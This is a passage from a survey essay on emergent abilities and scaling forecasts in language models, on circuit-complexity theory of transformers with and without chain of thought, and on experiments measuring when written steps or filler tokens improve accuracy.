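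This method predicted the sharp rise on MMLU, which the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. On arithmetic, both did reasonably well, but the S-shaped curve missed the acceleration in improvement.

Wu and Lo chose the thresholds by hand after looking at the whole curve. For MMLU they set the threshold at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly where performance on the easy questions begins its final rise, and used every model up to that point. They also chose the polynomials to suit shapes they had already seen. Fifth-degree polynomials can take almost any value outside the range of the data, and on MMLU the easy curve came out too high and the hard one too low, so the errors offset each other in the average. The procedure is good evidence that the overall average hides useful information, but much weaker evidence that someone without the larger models' results could have predicted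 the jump.

### Small models on a simpler language

The methods so far take a small model as it is, but another approach is to give it less to learn. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked why models with around 125 million parameters could rarely keep a text coherent for more than a few words. English itself might be too complicated for them, or they might be using up their capacity on the wide range of facts and subjects in web text.

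For the 2023 paper "TinyStories", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. The stories would have been very repetitive without outside variety, so each prompt included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and often a feature such as a bad ending. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, and larger ones with a single layer, were trained only on these stories and wrote several paragraphs of consistent and nearly grammatical prose.

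The small models also showed some reasoning. In one prompt, Lily asks her mother for a dog and her mother refuses, "so instead she asked". A model with 2.5 million parameters continued with "her mom if she could have a dog". One with 33 million had her ask her dad for a cat. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, gave her a Chihuahua. These are single completions chosen as illustrations. For a more systematic evaluation, Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade completions of about 50 story openings, as a teacher would.

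Writing several coherent paragraphs tests how well a model handles its own output as well as how well it predicts text, because each sentence has to fit the ones it has already written. A model one-fiftieth the size of GPT-2 could do this as long as it kept to simple subjects such as soup, sandcastles and butterflies. However, much larger models wrote the stories it was trained on, and they may have made those stories easier to learn from in ways other than limiting the vocabulary.

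Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, avoided that problem by filtering ordinary text. They kept passages made up almost entirely of about 21,000 words found in transcripts of speech to children, which left 22 billion tokens, and trained models of 100 and 165 million parameters on them. They then tested the models on eight standard tests without solved examples, using both the full tests and only the questions that used the simple vocabulary. The comparison models, Pythia and OPT, were trained on ordinary text.

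| Model | Average on full tests | Average on simple-vocabulary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165M | 56% | 64% |
| Pythia, 1B | 61% | 62% |
| OPT, 1.3B | 66% | 67% |
| Guessing | 45% | 45% |

The small model thus matched one six times its size on the kind of language it was trained on, but did worse on other language. Its lead over Pythia on the simple questions, however, depends on one test, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 79% on it and Pythia 50%. All the models' scores on the filtered test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the filter left very few questions, perhaps only 14. Without RTE, Pythia is slightly ahead, at 63% to 62%.

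Even so, coming close to a billion-parameter model is a good result for a model with 165 million parameters. Both experiments suggest that abilities seemed to require a minimum model size partly because the models also had to learn everything else in the training text. They don't show that a small model could have the same ability across the whole of English.

### Abilities that prompts do not reach yet

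A model may also have an ability before any ordinary request brings it out. The clearest demonstration comes from image generators, not language models. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. The training images were 32 by 32 pixels and showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data.

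At first the models drew something close to one of the combinations they had seen. Later in training, their output shifted quite abruptly towards the right one. Around that time, Park and colleagues could already get small blue circles by adjusting the network's internal representations directly, well before the ordinary request produced them. So the models learned to vary size and colour separately before they could do so when asked. They first learned whichever property differed more visibly in the training images. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made them learn colour sooner.

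Park and colleagues suspect that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities this way, but this is still a hypothesis for language models. Changing a network's internals is also a stronger intervention than rewording a prompt, and the experimenters knew exactly what they were looking for.

For language models, they cite BIG-bench tasks on which chain of thought greatly improved poor scores, and infer that the models were already competent but badly prompted. But writing out the steps also gave the models intermediate results to read, so the improvement doesn't show that a single forward pass could have produced the answer. The internal adjustments to the image models come closer to showing that.

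### How well the forecasts work

OpenAI raised hopes for forecasting in March 2023, when it wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had predicted the model's coding scores from much smaller models. Later papers disagree about how much less compute the smaller models used. Snell and colleagues put it at 1,000 times less, and Hu and colleagues at more than 10,000 times less. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method and acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict.

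Even 1,000 times is far beyond the 4.3 times that Snell and colleagues managed, but they had a harder problem. OpenAI was extending a trend in scores that were already above zero, while Snell and colleagues were trying to predict where a trend would start, using models that still scored at chance. Berti and colleagues describe a third approach, which uses small models' scores on simpler tasks to predict a large model's performance on a harder one. Somebody must first identify simpler tasks that small models can already do and whose scores track the harder task.

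Visible trends are not always reliable either. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks that an earlier study had used to argue for predictable scaling. Eighteen (39%) fitted a simple formula. The rest got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Emergence is thus one of several ways a forecast can fail, and a method designed to catch jumps will not help with the others.

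They also found that the loss used as a yardstick can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on one body of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Changing the test set-up could be just as disruptive. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's, where the models had a different architecture and the questions a different number of options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. (Lourie and colleagues had to leave out one task because the testing software had marked wrong answers as correct.)

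The 39% figure comes from one collection of models, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasting. Lourie and colleagues allowed that better technique might improve forecasts, and in 2026 *Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie also led, identified one likely cause of poor ones, which is that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

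A badly tuned series of small models can therefore make progress look irregular when it isn't. Tuning the models well makes their loss predictable, but loss is not a task score. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the finding, which Du and colleagues also reported, that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal. Comparing two designs by loss is reasonable if both are trained on the same data, but it doesn't establish how high a future model will score on a task or at what point its score will rise above chance.

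Two other papers also address the difficulty of predicting task scores reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as an open challenge and tries to predict scores without a fixed formula for the curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, rather than forecasting a single score. It also cites evidence that training on the test tasks makes scores look more predictable, so a regular curve across recent models may partly reflect how many developers have prepared their models for the test.

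## What feeding output back adds in theory, 2023 to 2026

Tests on existing models cannot settle whether some larger model would solve a task in a single forward pass. Since 2023, theorists have tried to answer that question with proofs about what a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, could compute with the best possible weights. They compare a transformer that must answer immediately with one that can first write intermediate tokens and read them back.

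### Why a single pass runs out of steps

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. Each layer updates every position, using what the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. Only the layers run one after another, so a calculation that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. A longer prompt adds parallel work but no layers.

Suppose a model has to follow five cups through a shuffle. Cups A to E start in positions 1 to 5, and the prompt lists eight swaps:

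| Step | Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | D A E C B |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | E A D C B |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | E C D A B |

If the model writes the right-hand column as it goes, at every step it only has to find the latest arrangement, find the next swap and exchange two letters. A list of 8,000 swaps needs more passes, but no more work per pass.

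A model that answers at once has to work out "E C D A B" from the list of swaps within its layers. At one swap per layer, 8,000 swaps would take 8,000 layers. A quicker way is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, which the network can work out without knowing where any cup is. For example, steps 1 and 2 together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. Each round of merging halves the list, so eight swaps take three rounds and 8,000 take 13. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, while the number of layers is fixed.

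### The class TC0

Theorists make this argument precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length *n*, provided the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gates are NOT, which takes one input, and AND, OR and MAJORITY, which take any number. MAJORITY outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

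The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) explains why a forward pass fits into this class. A small circuit can compute each operation in a layer, and connecting these circuits in order gives a circuit of fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. The argument assumes that the network stores its numbers with a precision of about log *n* bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that if the precision stays constant as inputs get longer, a forward pass fits into the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

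TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers, adding up a list of them, and computing parity. So the TC0 limit does not explain why GPT-3 got two-digit multiplication wrong, or why it split its probability evenly between odd and even in Gwern's test. At log precision, a network with the right weights could do either task in one pass.

The five-cup problem, however, is probably outside TC0 if the list can be any length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. A fixed-depth solution for the cups would therefore give one for everything in NC1. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds, and fixed-depth circuits can handle four. Other problems that theorists place outside TC0 include deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way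 streets and computing the output of a given logic circuit.

"Probably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input length. Few theorists expect that, but even widely used conjectures can come into doubt. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that their AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on this 25-year-old conjecture about how long certain puzzles take to solve. The reported disproof does not affect the results about transformers, which rest on other conjectures.

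Proving that circuits cannot do something is also very hard. For general circuits, which have no limit on depth, theorists had long been unable to show that comparable problems need more gates than some fixed multiple of *n*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found what may be the first such result in a November 2026 paper by an OpenAI model. By their analysis, detecting duplicates in a list needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, where *a* is a positive constant. Other specialists have yet to confirm this.

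### How many written steps are enough

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the token enters at the first layer again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed for three cases that how much a model gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input.

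If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so that an input a thousand times longer adds about ten steps, the model gains almost nothing. Li and colleagues explain that a shallow circuit can examine every possible chain at once, find the one the network would have written, and read off its answer. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, for example, allow only 1,024 chains. The number of possible chains grows as a power of *n*, which TC0 allows, so the whole procedure stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit and knew of no reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

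If the number of steps grows in proportion to *n*, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once from start to finish. Formally, it can recognise every regular language. Tracking the five cups is such a problem, because the machine only has to store which of 120 arrangements the cups are in.

If the number of steps can grow as any power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for that many steps would usually be impractical.

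The results for chains that grow in proportion to *n*, or as a power of *n*, follow from a pair of bounds that compare transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those that some transformer solves with about *t* written tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

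TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

The left half holds because a transformer can simulate the machine one token per step. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer does the following:

1. Add up all the moves so far to get the current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
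3. Read the symbol it wrote then.

A record of changes can thus do the work of a tape, even though the model can never erase a token.

The left half of the bound assumes that attention, which decides how much each position draws on the others, divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. The construction also needs a slightly unusual form of normalisation, and no position may attend to itself. The right half, which limits what transformers can do, holds without these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with log precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

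Li and colleagues similarly proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* steps. At each step, it looks up one gate's two inputs, which are either in the prompt or among the values it has already written, and writes the gate's output. The network needs only a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits per number, and its internal vectors can be as short as about log *n*. However, the list of gates is stored in the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, so each input length needs its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal use a single set of weights for all lengths, as a real model does.

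The advantage of written steps depends on a conjecture at log precision but not at constant precision, because theorists have proved that AC0 does not contain every problem in P.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of the five. Training on written steps also gives a model more teaching, because it sees the correct intermediate results. To control for this, they gave some models the running result as a training target at every position but did not let them read those results back. Only the models that read the steps as input learned the task well, so the extra teaching was not enough.

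The theory also explains why a row of dots did not help LaMDA in Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiments. Such filler adds width and not depth, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Ceiling of a Task*. It could still help a model that has learned to use the extra positions for parallel work.

### More layers instead of more text

These limits concern a fixed network and inputs of unlimited length. Real prompts are finite, and a developer can build a deeper network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how deep it would have to be. By merging neighbours in rounds, as with the cups, a network can track the state of any machine with fixed memory through *n* inputs if it has

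4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements. (The paper gives 107, which leaves out the rounding.) With 80 layers, the number in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the limit is about 260,000, and with GPT-3's 96 it is about 4 million.

This changes what the TC0 result means in practice. Wei and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that the number of layers might have to grow at least in proportion to the number of dependent steps. For tasks whose steps can merge in pairs, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a large model has enough layers to do long chains of such steps in one pass. If it fails at twenty swaps, the cause is what it learned rather than a lack of layers.

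Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to follow sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, meaning those made by an even number of swaps. They recorded the longest sequence that the best network of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The fitted length rose from about 23 rearrangements at 6 layers to about 310 at 24, doubling with roughly every five added layers. Widening the network helped much less, as doubling the width at six layers added only about seven rearrangements.

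This complicates measuring scale by parameter count. Going from 6 layers to 24 roughly quadruples the layers' parameter count, and so does doubling the width. On this task, the added depth makes the manageable sequence 13 times longer, while doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 takes it from 23 to 30. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore differ greatly in how much they need written steps.

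A looped transformer gets its depth by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The number of repetitions can grow with the input, and no text goes back in. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log *n* repetitions are enough both for the cups and for finding a route through a network. For routes, the transformer first works out which places are one link apart, then two, four, eight and so on. The table compares the ways of adding computation, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1:

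| What grows with input length *n* | Problems the transformer can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only those in TC0 | No |
| Width or filler tokens, as a power of *n* | Only those in TC0 | No |
| Written steps, as log *n* | Only those in TC0 | No |
| Repetitions of a block of layers, as log *n* | All regular languages, and routes through networks | Yes |
| Written steps, in proportion to *n* | All regular languages, and some harder problems | Yes |
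| Written steps, as any power of *n* | Exactly those in P | Yes |

Looping needs far fewer repetitions than writing needs tokens for some problems, but it can't replace writing for others. For example, log *n* rounds of looping probably can't compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, because the circuit's steps don't merge in pairs.

Some experimental models feed a hidden vector back as input instead of a token, and others produce text by refining a whole draft several times. He and colleagues apply the same reasoning to both. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the procedure is still a shallow circuit. It can escape that limit only if the number of dependent rounds can grow with the problem, and a written chain of thought is just one way to achieve that.

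He and colleagues also extend the argument from perfect scores to average ones. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. However a model is trained, its accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said. For long sequences of even rearrangements, the ceiling is chance, or 1 in 60. This too must depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task perfectly. So no training method can compress the reasoning on such a task into a few tokens for inputs of every length. But the ceiling applies only once the input is long enough relative to the network's depth. In the experiments, networks trained without written steps could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

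### A universal computer made of completions

The most general claim about feedback is that chaining a language model's outputs is enough to make a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved this in January 2026 in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*.

The proof uses a Lag system, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. Its memory is a string of symbols, and it follows a list of rules. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, adds the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is *p q r s* and a rule says that *p q* produces *t*, the next string is *q r s t*, and the next rule is the one for *q r*. Because each step removes a symbol from the front and adds output to the back, the system can eventually reach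 every part of its memory.

The researchers translated a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and 2 tape symbols, into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Fourteen of the rules output two symbols, and the rest output one. Without the two-symbol rules, the string that serves as the system's memory could never grow longer than the original input, and the system would not be universal.

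A language model can run the universal machine with the help of a surrounding program, which shows it only the first two symbols of the string and adds its reply to the end. The model only has to give the right output for each of the 1,857 pairs, and testers can check them all. With random sampling switched off, the model always gives the same reply to the same pair, so passing every check proves that it will run the universal machine correctly on any input.

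Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had already done this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, with 2,027 rules and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version also used a Gemini model, but Google then retired that model, so outsiders could no longer check the demonstration. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore repeated it with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public. Their system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, contained all the rules. An automated search revised the prompt's wording, using the rules the model still got wrong as feedback, until the model got all 1,857 right.

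A chatbot normally continues from the end of the text and can see as much of the earlier text as fits in its context window. Here the program reads from the front of the string and writes at the back, and each call to the model starts afresh. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement may seem peculiar, since models learn to predict the next token, not one placed at the far end of a string. It is a form of iterated completion, in which a program chooses which part of the earlier output to feed back to the model.

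Lewandowski and colleagues then tested networks that had received no training. An untrained network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained an encoder to turn each symbol into a list of numbers for the network's input, and a decoder to turn the network's output back into a symbol. They kept the network's random weights frozen and trained only the encoder and decoder until the combination got every rule right. They tried three kinds of network, including one based on attention, with 30 random starts for each. Every run succeeded when the lists had 64 numbers, but smaller networks sometimes failed.

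They conclude that training does not give language models their computational power. They also argue that a model's failures at planning or mathematics are not due to an inherent limit on computation, because some prompt would in principle produce the right behaviour.

### From universality to abilities

The proof is sound, but it shows much less about abilities than that conclusion suggests. The network is only one part of the universal machine, along with the program that moves symbols along the string and whatever supplies the rules. For Llama 4, the system prompt supplies the rules, so the model only has to find the right one and copy out its result.

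For the untrained networks, the codebook probably supplies most of the rules. Each of the 1,857 rules selects one of 249 symbols, which takes about 15,000 bits in total to specify. The codebook has 64 adjustable numbers for each symbol, or about 16,000 in all, so it could hold every rule by storing about one bit per number. The frozen network also contributes, because the encoder handles each symbol separately and only the network combines the two symbols. But the network mixes its inputs arbitrarily, and training the codebook turned that mixture into the required rules.

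A universal machine also needs a program. To make it solve a word problem, someone would have to know a method for solving word problems, translate it into the machine's symbols and put it on the string. The theorem guarantees that a suitable string exists for any computable task, but it does not show how to find one. Players of AI Dungeon, by contrast, got correct sums by asking a character to explain her working, because GPT-3 had learned something about how people do sums.

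Networks also often fail to learn computations they could express. He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long sequences drawn from another set of 60 elements, a task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Without written steps, the networks reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128. A network gets that score if it works out the part of the answer that depends on counting and guesses the rest, so training had not found the circuit for the part left to guessing.

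In another experiment, He and colleagues trained networks to write the running result only after every *k*-th rearrangement, so that each written step had to combine several. These networks did no better than chance. He and colleagues take this as support for the theory, but a four-layer network could follow about 30 rearrangements in a single pass when trained with the running result as a target at every position. Combining two is well within its reach, so the networks seem to have failed to learn a computation they could perform. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers can teach a transformer to reason, but only with suitable training data.

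Outside the proofs, reliability is a further obstacle. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the even-rearrangement task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every orientation, so each step was only a lookup. Using its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. If an answer requires every step to be right, those scores correspond to about 89% and 86% accuracy per step. Beyond eight rotations, no model they tested scored above 7.5%. The universality proof avoids this problem by checking every possible step in advance, which nobody can do for ordinary prose.

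The proof also requires a string that can grow without limit, but a chain of thought has to fit into a finite context window unless an outside program stores the rest.

Lewandowski and colleagues answer the objection that an untrained network has no useful abilities by arguing that training supplies programmability, the ease with which a user can get the behaviour they want. A trained model responds to instructions in English, while an untrained one needs a specially constructed code. On this view, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning save users work they would otherwise have to do searching for better prompts, and "Let's think step by step" makes a model easier to program.

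The term "programmability" is useful because it separates what a system could compute under some encoding from what it does when prompted. But using it concedes most of the objection, because the 2022 tables recorded only what models did when prompted. Universality cannot explain why writing out steps helped the largest LaMDA model with word problems but did not help the smaller ones, since even a tiny untrained network can be part of a universal computer. If programmability explains the difference, then it is what improved with scale, but Lewandowski and colleagues do not measure how it changes with a language model's size or training.

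## Which abilities need written steps and which come with scale alone, 2022 to 2026

The proofs about feedback assume the best possible weights. Researchers test the same model with and without written steps to see what trained models gain from feedback.

### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared scores with and without written steps, with 1,218 results in all. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average scores were 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

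They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same split. The gain from written steps reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or none on common sense and reading comprehension. The split also appeared within MMLU, where as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out calculations. Models did better still when they only set up the problem formally and a conventional program solved it.

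Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested a more specific prediction. If steps help because one forward pass has room for only a few dependent operations, direct answers should get worse as problems need more operations, while answers with steps should hold up. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses after seeing some results from one model, but before analysing scores by number of operations. On GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored as follows, with direct answers limited to 32 tokens:

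| Calculations needed | Number of problems | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The 7.1% is one correct answer out of 14. But on MATH, a set of harder problems, the accuracy of direct answers also fell as problems got longer, from 45.5% to 15.4%, while the accuracy of answers with steps fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The gap stayed about as large when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

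The theorem that inspired the study applies only to prompts far longer than any computer could hold, as Kurtulush acknowledges. It therefore can't explain why a model with 64 layers struggles with four to six calculations. More likely, the model has not learned to do them in one pass. Kurtulush had also expected written steps to lower scores on MMLU and ARC Challenge, where most questions require a fact, but they raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points.

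Steps do sometimes lower scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared two models on 25 tasks. These are some of the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% |
| Working out who is lying (yes or no) | 51% | 92% |
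| Tracking three shuffled objects | 33% | 63% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 16% | 45% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 74% | 79% |
| Recommending a film | 63% | 53% |
| Choosing the funniest change to a name | 71% | 62% |

On the lying and object-tracking tasks, direct answers were about as accurate as guessing. Writing out steps made both models worse at recommending films and at jokes about names, perhaps because these tasks depend on associations that are hard to put into an argument.

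Mehrafarin and Konstas also looked for a way to get the answers with less writing. They took internal states from a model's written solution, inserted each one into a direct-answer run of the same question, and noted which ones led to the correct answer. From these they calculated a direction for each question and turned one internal state of the direct prompt towards it. Llama's average over the 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written steps, and it wrote about 19 tokens instead of 197. However, the method uses both a written solution and the correct answer to find each direction, so some of the gain may come from passing the answer to the model. A single direction averaged over a whole task brought no gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could have solved the tasks without written steps.

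### Models with a reasoning switch

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models with and without written reasoning on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, which has the same underlying network. Without reasoning, the models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, and every model failed on the hardest ones.

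Outside mathematics and puzzles, the results are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that in tests of inferring what other people think, reasoning models clearly beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one benchmark, ToMBench, but lost to them in every pairing on another, ToMATO. The paired models may differ in training as well as in how much they write, so this comparison is less clean than turning reasoning on and off in the same model. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models sorted comments into fine-grained emotions, but lowered scores in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks.

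In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without written steps on tasks that involve working through a word letter by letter, even though such tasks seem well suited to written steps. Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognising palindromes when it wrote out steps. Scores without written steps were already close to the maximum, so there was little left to gain.

### Remembering a fact

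Written steps make some models much better at recalling facts, even though recalling a single fact involves no calculation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than three percentage points on either.

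GPT-5's gain came partly from answering more questions. With minimal reasoning, it got 14.6% of the FRAMES questions right and 10.4% wrong, so it presumably left the other 75% unanswered. Among the questions it did answer, accuracy rose from 58% to 81%, a smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers to each question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. Some facts that the models failed to produce in a hundred attempts without reasoning were therefore already in the weights. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions needed only one fact, and reasoning did not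 clearly help more on the complex ones.

To find out why reasoning helped, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra length mattered, although accuracy on SimpleQA fell beyond about 2,000 tokens.

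The content of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had recalled, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. The model seems to recall answers better when related facts it has just recalled are in its prompt. If some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

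Gekhman and colleagues report that weaker models gained more from reasoning. But they measured the gain relative to the score without reasoning, which makes the same rise in points look larger for a weaker model. A rise from 20% to 30% counts as a 50% improvement, while a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 17%. They tested only three models, so the trend is suggestive at best.

### Dots in place of steps

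Filler is text that carries no information about the question, such as "Let me think." repeated. The tester usually supplies it, in which case none of the model's own output is fed back into generation.

Adding filler before the answer, such as a row of dots, did not help early language models. It had failed with LaMDA, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites similar failures with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The paper showed that training could change this, using a network with 34 million parameters trained to say whether any three entries in a list added up to zero, ignoring carries. With dots before the answer, the network reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it failed even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only if its training included written solutions whose parts could be worked out independently. Solutions in which later steps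 depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use them, which is what one would expect if filler adds only parallel work.

Larger models have since begun to benefit without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, describe measurements by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had models answer questions that link several facts without a chain of thought. Counting numbers inserted before the answer, 300 of them, raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three links from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open models, using dots, numbers or the alphabet:

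| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of an Indian state | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Short systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Short systems of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

(The first three rows give one example question from each task.)

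Filler placed before the question did not help. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the internal states at the filler positions, they found the first atomic number at the early positions, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. On the task with one recalled fact, they copied the states at 100 dots from one question into another, and in 13% of cases the model gave the answer to the question the states came from. So these models calculate at the dots, at least on problems with a couple of intermediate values.

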